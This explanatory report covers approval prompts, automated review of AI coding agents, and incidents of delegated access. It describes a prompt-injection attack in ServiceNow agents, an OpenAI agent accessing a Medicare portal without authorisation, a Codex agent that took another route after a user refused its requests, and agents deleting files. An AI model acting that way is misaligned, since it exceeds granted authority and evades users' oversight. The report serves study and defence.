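Approval rates cover only the prompts that appear, and many users have reduced how many they see. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule by hand that lets some shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt.

A rule can be narrow, such as one that allows only a program that formats code. But a rule such as `Bash(python:*)` allows any command that begins with `python`, and a Python program can delete files or send them over the internet. Anthropic considers such rules practically the same as allowing everything. It reports that 5 percent of users allow every shell command and another 43 percent have rules like the Python one. It does not make clear whether "users" here means all active users or only those who wrote a rule. If it means all active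 users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If it means only those who wrote a rule, about a quarter of active users wrote a very broad one.

A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off. Because this is a share of sessions, heavy users count for more. The figure is good evidence that users find the prompts a nuisance but weaker evidence of fatigue, since someone working on an isolated test machine with nothing valuable on it may reasonably decide she doesn't need the prompts.

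Experienced users turn on full automatic approval more often than new users, according to a February 2026 Anthropic study described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. New users did so in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its work steps compared with about 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy in which experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong.

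That reading is plausible, and it counts against the view that experienced users simply stop paying attention. However, people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. An interruption also comes too late for an action that takes a second and can't be undone.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm under manual approval with the harm under automated review, which it calls auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and only from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A language model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant a reversible change confined to the user's workspace, 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible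 harm to a whole company.

Among flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with automated review. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions rather than all sessions, which makes them hard to interpret. If each mode had 10,000 sessions and 63 of them involved serious unrequested harm, the two modes would be equally safe. But if the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automated ones, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share would be 6.3 percent for manual sessions and 2.4 percent for automated ones. Automated sessions might be flagged more often if, for example, the systems tended to flag sessions in which the automated check had blocked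 something. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, or why.

Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic still advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and if they follow this advice, the most dangerous work ends up in the manual group. Sessions in that group may also have involved little manual review, because many users have written broad rules. The comparison is therefore between automated review and ordinary practice, including its shortcuts. This is relevant to choosing a default setting, but it doesn't show that automated review is better than review by a careful person. Anthropic wrote in March that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to automated review is "arguably a regression".

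### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a study from outside Anthropic, analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Most are bug reports on GitHub, and the rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and a public vulnerability database. They include 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that had not yet caused known harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its output.

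They found that user review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt had not told the user enough to make an informed decision. The two groups overlap slightly, but at least 74 of the 105 cases involved automatic approval and no uninformative prompt. The cases therefore mostly show what can happen when people turn prompts off, rather than when they read them carelessly.

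Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, showed one user an uninformative prompt. The user had asked it to replace one word in one file. The prompt displayed a dense script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched for the result. It also included an option to turn off future prompts for `sed -i`, a command that edits files. Someone who chose that option to finish this trivial job would also have lost the chance to review later edits made with the same command.

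Public reports show that agents can cause serious harm. Where the reports made it possible to tell, 40 percent of the losses were partly or wholly unrecoverable. The reports can't show how often approval prompts work, because a user who refuses a harmful command usually has no damage to report. They also don't show how common damage is, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without any.

### How practitioners say they decide

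*Let the Agent Do It?* reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and a later survey of 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. The researchers recruited participants through professional contacts, online communities and personal recommendations. More than half of the survey respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil, and people with strong views on permissions may have been more likely to volunteer.

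| Response about permission requests | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Take more care over writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges | 76.6% |
| Take more care when the request is unexpected | 63.6% |

These answers suggest that many people read some prompts more carefully than others. A user who skims requests to read files and studies requests to delete them could approve 97 percent of prompts without being careless. Of the respondents, 82.2 percent were more willing to grant access when the agent worked in an isolated environment, and 67.3 percent were less willing when a request didn't fit the task. In addition, 61.7 percent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

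Interviewees also described fatigue. One said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." Another described reading nothing when a delivery was due in three hours. Since all of this is self-reported, the table probably overstates how carefully people read. Even people who read carefully may not know what they are approving. One interviewee approved a request expecting one action and got another, and 62.6 percent of the full survey sample doubted that agents always do what they claim.

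The same interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. He could not tell whether the new route respected his refusals. A "no" can mean "don't run this command" or "don't pursue this approach at all", and the usual button doesn't show which one the user means.

### What can replace a prompt for every action

Developers have several ways to reduce the number of prompts or make each one more useful. They can also combine them.

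Rules written in advance settle whole classes of requests. Ana, or an administrator at firm A, might let P read calendars, forbid it to delete anything and require it to ask before paying. Rules work well for actions that recur in the same form, such as reading a calendar. They work less well for shell commands, because most tools check a rule against the command's text, not its effect. A rule against the deletion command `rm` doesn't cover a Python program that deletes the same file, and such filters played a part in 52 of the 290 reports. Rules can also be too strict for the task. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a Cursor user who switched off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. People also may not write protective rules. Participants in Yan's experiment set most of theirs to "ask".

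Approving a whole plan replaces many small decisions with one. P would list the steps of Ana's trip, with a price limit for each, and she would approve the list. NIST calls such lists "flight plans" and suggests them to reduce consent fatigue. Ana's approval limits P only if something outside P checks each later action against the plan and stops P when it departs from it. The plan also has to leave room for surprises, such as a full conference hotel, and the more room it leaves, the less her approval limits P.

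If the software prompts Ana only for risky actions, she can save her attention for decisions that may need it. The software lets P read a timetable without asking her, but asks before P makes a payment, deletes something or messages a stranger. The survey suggests that many people already divide their attention this way. Sorting actions by risk is difficult because the same action can be harmless or serious depending on the circumstances. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether and how an action can be undone. Ana could then be less cautious about deleting a file that has a backup than about deleting the only copy.

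Approval can also take place on a separate device. The OpenID Foundation's standard for this is Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, or CIBA. Suppose P has been waiting for a cheaper fare and finds one on Sunday:

1. P sends a request to firm A's authorization server. It identifies Ana and the access P needs, and may include a short message for her to see.
2. The server gives P a reference number and sends a notification to Ana's phone.
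3. Ana reads the request on her phone, proves who she is, and allows or refuses it.
4. P asks the server for the result at intervals, or the server notifies P. If Ana agreed, P receives an access token.

With CIBA, P doesn't need to open a browser on Ana's computer, and she can approve a payment long after giving P the task. The server can also describe the exact payment if both sides use the structured permissions of RFC 9396. The server controls the approval screen, although P may still supply part of the text. But CIBA doesn't reduce the number of requests, and requests sent to a phone can more easily reach Ana at a bad moment. If she is on a plane, a request may expire before she sees it.

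A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the agent can reach only certain files and network addresses. The user no longer has to judge each command, because the sandbox limits what any command can do. But its boundary is hard to set correctly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links 41 reports to sandboxes that blocked legitimate work, such as running a project's tests, or failed to protect files inside the boundary. Some products respond to a blocked command by asking the user whether to run it outside the sandbox, which brings the prompts back. Sandboxes also suit programming better than Ana's trip, since P can't book a flight without contacting outside services.

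The same researchers built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user reviews them. While the agent works, the system prompts the user only about sensitive access, such as reading a secret key, because nobody can undo a leak. At the end, it shows the net changes to the files for the user to accept or discard. In 11 test tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the system held the changes from the other 3 for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with the system as without it and needed less input from the user. The tests did not measure how carefully real users would read the final summary. The system also can't hold back an email or a payment that has already left the computer.

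### How automated review works

With automated review, a second language model decides whether an action may go ahead. Anthropic described its design in March 2026:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that only read or search files, and edits inside the project folder, where the user can inspect them later.
2. Any other action, such as a shell command or a request to a website, goes to a fast filter that answers only yes or no and errs towards blocking.
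3. If the filter objects, the model examines the action again and reasons about it at length before deciding.
4. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system turns to the user.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a wrong decision, or the contents of files and web pages, which might contain planted instructions.

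In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the whole process blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. It also let through 17 percent of a set of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. When one user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, the model treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history. Automated review can therefore spare Ana many prompts, but it still has to determine how much authority her words gave P.

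Delegation makes this harder because when one agent gives a task to another, the instruction appears where a user's message normally would, so everything in it looks authorised. Anthropic's system therefore checks the task before handing it over, while the original conversation is still available for comparison. This is possible because the same system runs both agents. If P handed the booking to Q at company B, B's reviewing model would receive only what P wrote, unless firm A also sent Ana's instructions.

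### Who answers for a mistake

All these designs except CIBA move some decisions from the user to someone else. The last column of this table shows who would most naturally have to explain a mistake, not who would be legally liable.

| Design | What the user no longer decides | Who decides instead | Who would have to explain a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in advance | Requests that a rule covers | Whoever wrote the rules | The author of the rule, or the vendor if its software applied the rule wrongly |
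| Plan approval | The separate steps | The agent, within the plan | The user for what the plan clearly stated, the agent's operator for departures from it |
| Prompts for risky actions | Requests that the software considers safe | Whoever designed the sorting and set the threshold | The same party, for harmful requests that the user never saw |
| Separate device (CIBA) | Nothing, though the server controls the screen | The user | The user, unless the description was misleading |
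| Sandbox | Actions inside the boundary | Whoever drew the boundary | The same party for anything that gets out, the agent's operator for damage inside |
| Automated review | Most actions | The vendor's model, under settings that the user or an administrator can change | The vendor for its model and defaults, the administrator for changes to them |

The user's share is largest with CIBA, where the server records that she saw and agreed to a particular request. It is smallest when automated review is the default, because she may never have decided to use it. In October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow Claude Code in adopting that default. Anthropic says that automated review doesn't eliminate risk. Users who follow the advice to check high-stakes changes personally must still recognise which changes those are.

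### What regulators and researchers expect of human approval

In its August 2026 post, NIST warns that heavy reliance on human approval creates "a severe risk of consent fatigue". It compares this with attackers who send someone login notifications until she accepts one. NIST presents no data of its own, but its argument about accountability doesn't depend on an exact approval rate. Companies ask for approval partly to have proof that a person authorised an action. If Ana approved the payment without reading the request, the bank's record shows that she pressed a button but is little evidence of what she intended. NIST would keep human approval but wants companies to limit each agent's access first. It acknowledges that there may be no standard yet for using approval well.

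Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems, which include some used in hiring and lending, so that people can oversee them effectively. An approval button alone will not be enough, because the people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when something is wrong, and override or stop it. They must also remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority.

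An agent that books flights would probably fall outside the high-risk category. Even for high-risk systems, the Act does not generally require a person to approve every action, so a company could replace routine prompts with better-placed checks. Automated review could assist human overseers but not replace them, because the Act requires oversight by humans. A high approval rate wouldn't by itself prove a violation, but a record of approvals alone would be weak evidence of effective oversight.

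Some researchers doubt that people can provide this kind of oversight with present products. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that using agents wears down the skills needed to supervise them. People who delegate their work practise it less and follow it less closely, so they are least prepared when a rare failure requires them to step in. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that discourage scrutiny.

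This position paper draws on other people's studies, and its feedback loop is a hypothesis. The evidence that automation weakens human skills is older and broader than the evidence about agents, and some of the newer studies concern tasks such as writing essays. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent's user is expected to authorise actions while they are under way. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often, which suggests that some adaptation does occur but does not show whether those users catch more mistakes.

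Their remedies overlap with the designs above. They recommend setting limits within which an agent may act freely, reviewing related actions together, and requiring a deliberate check before a consequential step. They would sometimes slow approval on purpose, for instance by asking reviewers to record their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation. This need not conflict with NIST's warning if the slower checks are rare. They also want organisations to schedule breaks, rotate reviewers and have people regularly do the work without AI.

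Mitchell and colleagues also propose that an organisation plant known errors in an agent's output during ordinary work and count how many the reviewer catches, which approval rates don't show. A reviewer who starts to miss them could take a break or hand over to a colleague. The researchers acknowledge that this is also workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge the reviewer's performance.

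## What incidents and surveys show about delegated access

Organisations seldom plant errors to test their reviewers, so outsiders learn about failed controls mostly from incidents. Four cases from 2022 to 2026 bear on the three problems, although none involves a delegation chain as long as Ana's. Two are thefts by human intruders, one is a weakness that researchers demonstrated, and one involves an agent that went where nobody had sent it. For each case, the main questions are whose authority was used, what the receiving service could see, who could withdraw the authority, and how long the withdrawal took.

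### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors and can connect to their other systems. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), for example, used Drift as a contact channel and connected it to Salesforce, where Cloudflare keeps customer records and support cases. Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections.

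An intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025 and later entered Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens, according to The Hacker News (2025). From about 8 August to at least 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). Google's subsidiary Mandiant investigated the theft. Larsen and colleagues, who work for Mandiant and Google's threat intelligence group, believe the intruder's main aim was to search the exported data for passwords and keys to other systems.

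The authority came from Salesloft's customers, who had allowed Drift to use their accounts. Salesforce received genuine tokens, and its logs recorded the activity under the user account that each customer had set up for Drift. An investigator could therefore tell Drift's account from an employee's, which impersonation would have prevented. But the token did not distinguish Drift from a thief. The clearest differences were in the network addresses and the names of the programs that sent the requests, and Cloudflare used such traces to reconstruct the theft:

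| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 UTC | The intruder logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with a stolen credential |
| 17 August, 11:11 to 11:15 UTC | The intruder copies the text of Cloudflare's support cases |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens for Salesforce |
| 23 August | The two companies notify Cloudflare |
| 25 August | Cloudflare disables Drift's user account and revokes its secrets |
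| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its affected customers |

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce access for all customers at once, which took no more than a day. By then, more than a week had passed since the first login at Cloudflare, and three days since the copying, which took just over three minutes. Cloudflare could have disabled the account itself at any time but had no reason to suspect it. Even on 20 August, it did not know that Salesloft's action was connected to its own systems.

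A Shared Signals message might have reached Cloudflare before 23 August, too late to protect the support cases, but it could have helped protect the secrets inside them. Customers sometimes paste keys into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. Revoking Drift's tokens did not affect these 104. Cloudflare replaced them all in late August and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

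Drift's connections to other services lasted longer. On 26 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that, according to Salesloft, customers without a Salesforce connection were unaffected. Two days later they confirmed that the intruder had also taken tokens for an email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked those tokens, about 19 days after the intruder used them. Larsen and colleagues advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised and to replace the credentials in each connected service.

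Bank C would face the same risk if it accepted long-lived tokens held by company B. The bank could check every signature correctly and still pay a thief, because its safety would also depend on how well B stored the tokens.

### ServiceNow agents that enlist other agents

ServiceNow's Now Assist platform adds AI agents to the software that companies use for help desks and other internal services. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni reported that text planted in a record could mislead a harmless agent that later read the record. That agent could then enlist a more powerful one to change records, copy sensitive data or send emails, even though the user had never intended this.

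The Hacker News (2025) attributed the attack to default settings. Newly published agents were visible to other agents, and ServiceNow grouped agents into the same team, where they could call one another. The agents also normally ran with the rights of the user who had started the task, even if someone else had written the text they were reading. ServiceNow's protections against prompt injection did not prevent the attack.

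Suppose Ana asks a simple agent to summarise a help-desk request that a stranger wrote. If that agent enlists a second one, the second also works with Ana's rights. When it tries to change a record, the database allows the change because Ana is permitted to make it. This is the confused deputy problem split between an agent that reads the stranger's text and another that has the tools to act on it.

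Both agents stay within Ana's rights, so attenuation holds, but the first grant was too broad. If the first agent had received only the right to read one request, it could not have passed on the right to change records.

The customer's administrators can withdraw this authority. The recommended remedies are to divide agents into teams by duty, require human supervision for powerful agents, switch off the setting that can override this supervision, and watch for suspicious behaviour. Supervision adds approval requests, which can cause fatigue. Dividing agents into teams avoids this problem but prevents some useful cooperation between agents.

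Nobody can say how long a withdrawal would take in practice, because AppOmni reported a weakness, not an attack on a customer. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted by MIT, lists the finding as risk research, not as an incident. AppOmni announced it together with a product that blocks such attacks, so it had a reason to stress the danger. But ServiceNow's response supports the technical description. The company said the system worked as intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly.

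### An OpenAI agent on a Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. This was unauthorised access rather than a failure of delegation, because nobody with authority over the files had delegated any of it to the agent. There was therefore no delegation to trace and no token to revoke. OpenAI acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed government websites in ways they were not authorised to. The case shows how long an organisation can take to learn whose agent has been in its systems.

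An internal agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending accessed an Australian government health portal without using an account or password, so the portal had no user to identify. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the government's own systems did not detect the access, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why. The government learned of the access from OpenAI.

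Documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises, show where the time went:

1. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the access, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. This was 54 days after it happened.
2. On 10 September, another 29 days later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It used an address meant for security tips from the public.
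3. On 11 September, almost 36 hours after the email arrived, the agency's security staff found it in their daily check of the inbox.
4. On 15 September, they confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.

OpenAI emailed the agency 83 days after the access. It had taken nearly two thirds of that time to notice the problem and the rest to tell the agency. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the case nine days after the email.

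An agent identity could have shortened only part of this delay. If the agent had signed its web requests with a key belonging to OpenAI, as Web Bot Auth allows, the portal's log could have shown the company's name from the first day. Somebody at the agency would still have had to notice that the requests were improper. A channel such as Shared Signals would have helped only if the two organisations had set it up in advance, and an agent that goes somewhere unexpected is likely to reach organisations that have no such arrangement with its operator.

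No general rule set a deadline for OpenAI to notify the agency. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that reporting was then at their own discretion. In November the government accepted a review's recommendation to make reporting mandatory. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no deadlines and did not define when a model counts as out of control.

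OpenAI says it now monitors models in real time during testing and that this let it tell the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. If its account is accurate, this suggests that closer monitoring can remove much of the delay without any change to identity standards.

### Repeated login prompts at Uber

The best-known case of an attacker wearing somebody down with approval requests is older than today's agents. In September 2022, an attacker obtained an Uber contractor's password. According to the company's security update that month, the attacker had probably bought it after malware infected the contractor's own device. Uber also required a second check, so each login attempt sent the contractor an approval request. This blocked the attacker at first, but the contractor eventually accepted a request. The attacker then reached several other employees' accounts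 and gained wider permissions in tools such as Slack.

The attacker used the contractor's authority, and then that of other employees. Uber's login system received a correct password and the contractor's approval, just as it would have if the contractor had been logging in. Uber could block the accounts itself and said its monitoring had identified the problem quickly, but did not publish the time between the first login and the block.

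Deception, as well as fatigue, may have led the contractor to accept a request. The person who claimed responsibility told security researchers that he had sent requests for more than an hour, then written to the contractor, posing as Uber's IT staff, to say that accepting one would make them stop.

NIST uses attacks of this type as a warning about agents, but the comparison is imperfect. The contractor had not tried to log in and so should have refused every request. Ana expects requests from P and should approve most of them, so a bad one is harder to recognise.

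The remedies also differ. After the Uber attack, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recommended number matching, in which the login screen displays a number that the user must type into her phone. A user who receives an unexpected request doesn't know the number, so she can't approve it by reflex, though an attacker who is already chatting with her could tell her the number. With agents, number matching would confirm that a request came from the session Ana is using, but it wouldn't stop P's request to buy the wrong ticket, which would come from that session too.

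### Surveys of shared keys and separate identities

The cases show what can go wrong, and surveys suggest roughly how many organisations work in ways that would make it worse. If P and Q share a key, a service can't tell from the key which of them made a request, and revoking the key to stop Q also stops P.

Most published figures come from companies that sell a remedy. Strata Identity, which sells identity software, sponsored *Securing Autonomous AI Agents*, published in February 2026 by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Astrix Security, which sells protection for the credentials that programs use, sponsored the association's earlier survey, *The State of Non-Human Identity Security* (2024). Astrix also published its own audit of program code, *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, in October 2025. Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents and the interfaces they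 call, published *State of AI Agent Security 2026* in early 2026.

| Source | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, 2026 | 285 IT and security professionals, autumn 2025 | For agents, 44% use fixed API keys, 43% usernames and passwords, and 35% shared service accounts |
| Gravitee, 2026 | More than 900 executives and technical staff | About 22% treat agents as separate parties with their own identities |
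| Cloud Security Alliance, 2024 | 818 IT and security professionals | 20% have a formal process for revoking API keys |
| Astrix, 2025 | About 5,200 open-source MCP servers | 53% rely on fixed keys or similar long-lived secrets, and 8.5% use OAuth |

An API key is a fixed string that a program sends to a service, much like a password. The first survey's answers overlap because an organisation can use several methods. A company that uses fixed keys for one old system and OAuth for everything else counts towards the 44 percent, so the figure does not mean that 44 percent of agents use such keys. A random sample of 285 people would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, but people who answer a security survey are not a random sample, and the size of the resulting error is unknown.

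The code audit does not depend on what people remember or choose to report, but it counts published programs equally regardless of use, so an abandoned hobby project has the same weight as a server that thousands of companies rely on. If popular servers are more likely to use OAuth, 8.5 percent understates the share of connections that OAuth protects.

The revocation figure is the oldest and covers API keys in general. It also measures whether an organisation has a formal process for revoking keys, not whether it is able to revoke them. An organisation without a process may still delete a key within minutes of noticing a problem, while one with an excellent process may leave a stolen key active for weeks because it knows of no reason to revoke it. Cloudflare was in a position similar to the latter until 23 August.

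Despite these weaknesses, the surveys and the audit reach similar findings by different methods, so fixed keys and shared accounts probably remain common among organisations that use agents. The exact percentages are much less certain.

### How often failures happen

The Salesloft Drift case shows how hard it is to count the victims of even a single theft. The Hacker News (2025) reported in August that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, some of which may have lost nothing. By early September, 22 companies had publicly confirmed that they were affected, but that count leaves out any that kept quiet. Calculating how often such connections fail would also require the number of similar connections that nobody attacked.

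Surveys that ask only whether incidents have happened have a related problem, because they don't show how often. In May 2025 SailPoint, another identity vendor, published a survey of 353 IT professionals in which 80 percent said that their organisation's agents had taken unintended actions. If 100 companies each run 10,000 agent tasks a year and 80 of them see one unintended action each, the survey result is 80 percent and the rate is 80 per million tasks. If the same 80 companies see 100 each, the survey result is still 80 percent, but the rate is 8,000 per million. The word "unintended" can also cover anything from opening the wrong file to revealing a password.

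The number of known incidents also depends on whether companies search for them, and a company that reports none may not have looked. OpenAI found the Medicare access only because it reviewed old records. After OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of its own records and told the Australian parliament that it had found no similar cases on Australian sites, according to Infobae.

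### Whether a better token would have helped

In September 2025, CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account or what the intruder did in its environment. It was therefore unclear whether a token that works only with a secret key would have stopped the Salesloft Drift thief. If Drift had stored the key beside the token, the thief could have taken both. Keeping the key in hardware that never releases it would have stopped the thief, unless the intruder had enough control over Drift's systems to send requests from inside them and have the hardware approve each one.

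The intruder also took the refresh tokens that renew access, which would have reduced the benefit of shorter access-token lifetimes. Cloudflare has since begun replacing the secrets of its connected services every week. The intruder finished copying Cloudflare's data 4 days and 13 hours after first logging in. If a weekly replacement had fallen at a random time, the stolen credential would have had about a 35 percent chance of remaining valid throughout that period. The intruder could also have copied the data on the first day.

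Narrower permissions might have made the largest difference. A chat agent that only opens new support cases does not need to read old ones, and a token limited to opening cases could not have exported them. But some customers may have wanted Drift to look up earlier conversations, which would have required the same read access that made the theft possible.

In the ServiceNow case, a token limited to the user's task would probably have prevented the harm, if the software had set the limits from the user's request rather than the planted text. At the Medicare portal, the agent presented no token, so a better one would have made no difference. At Uber, the attacker logged in as the contractor, so any token the system issued afterwards would have been valid and in the attacker's hands.
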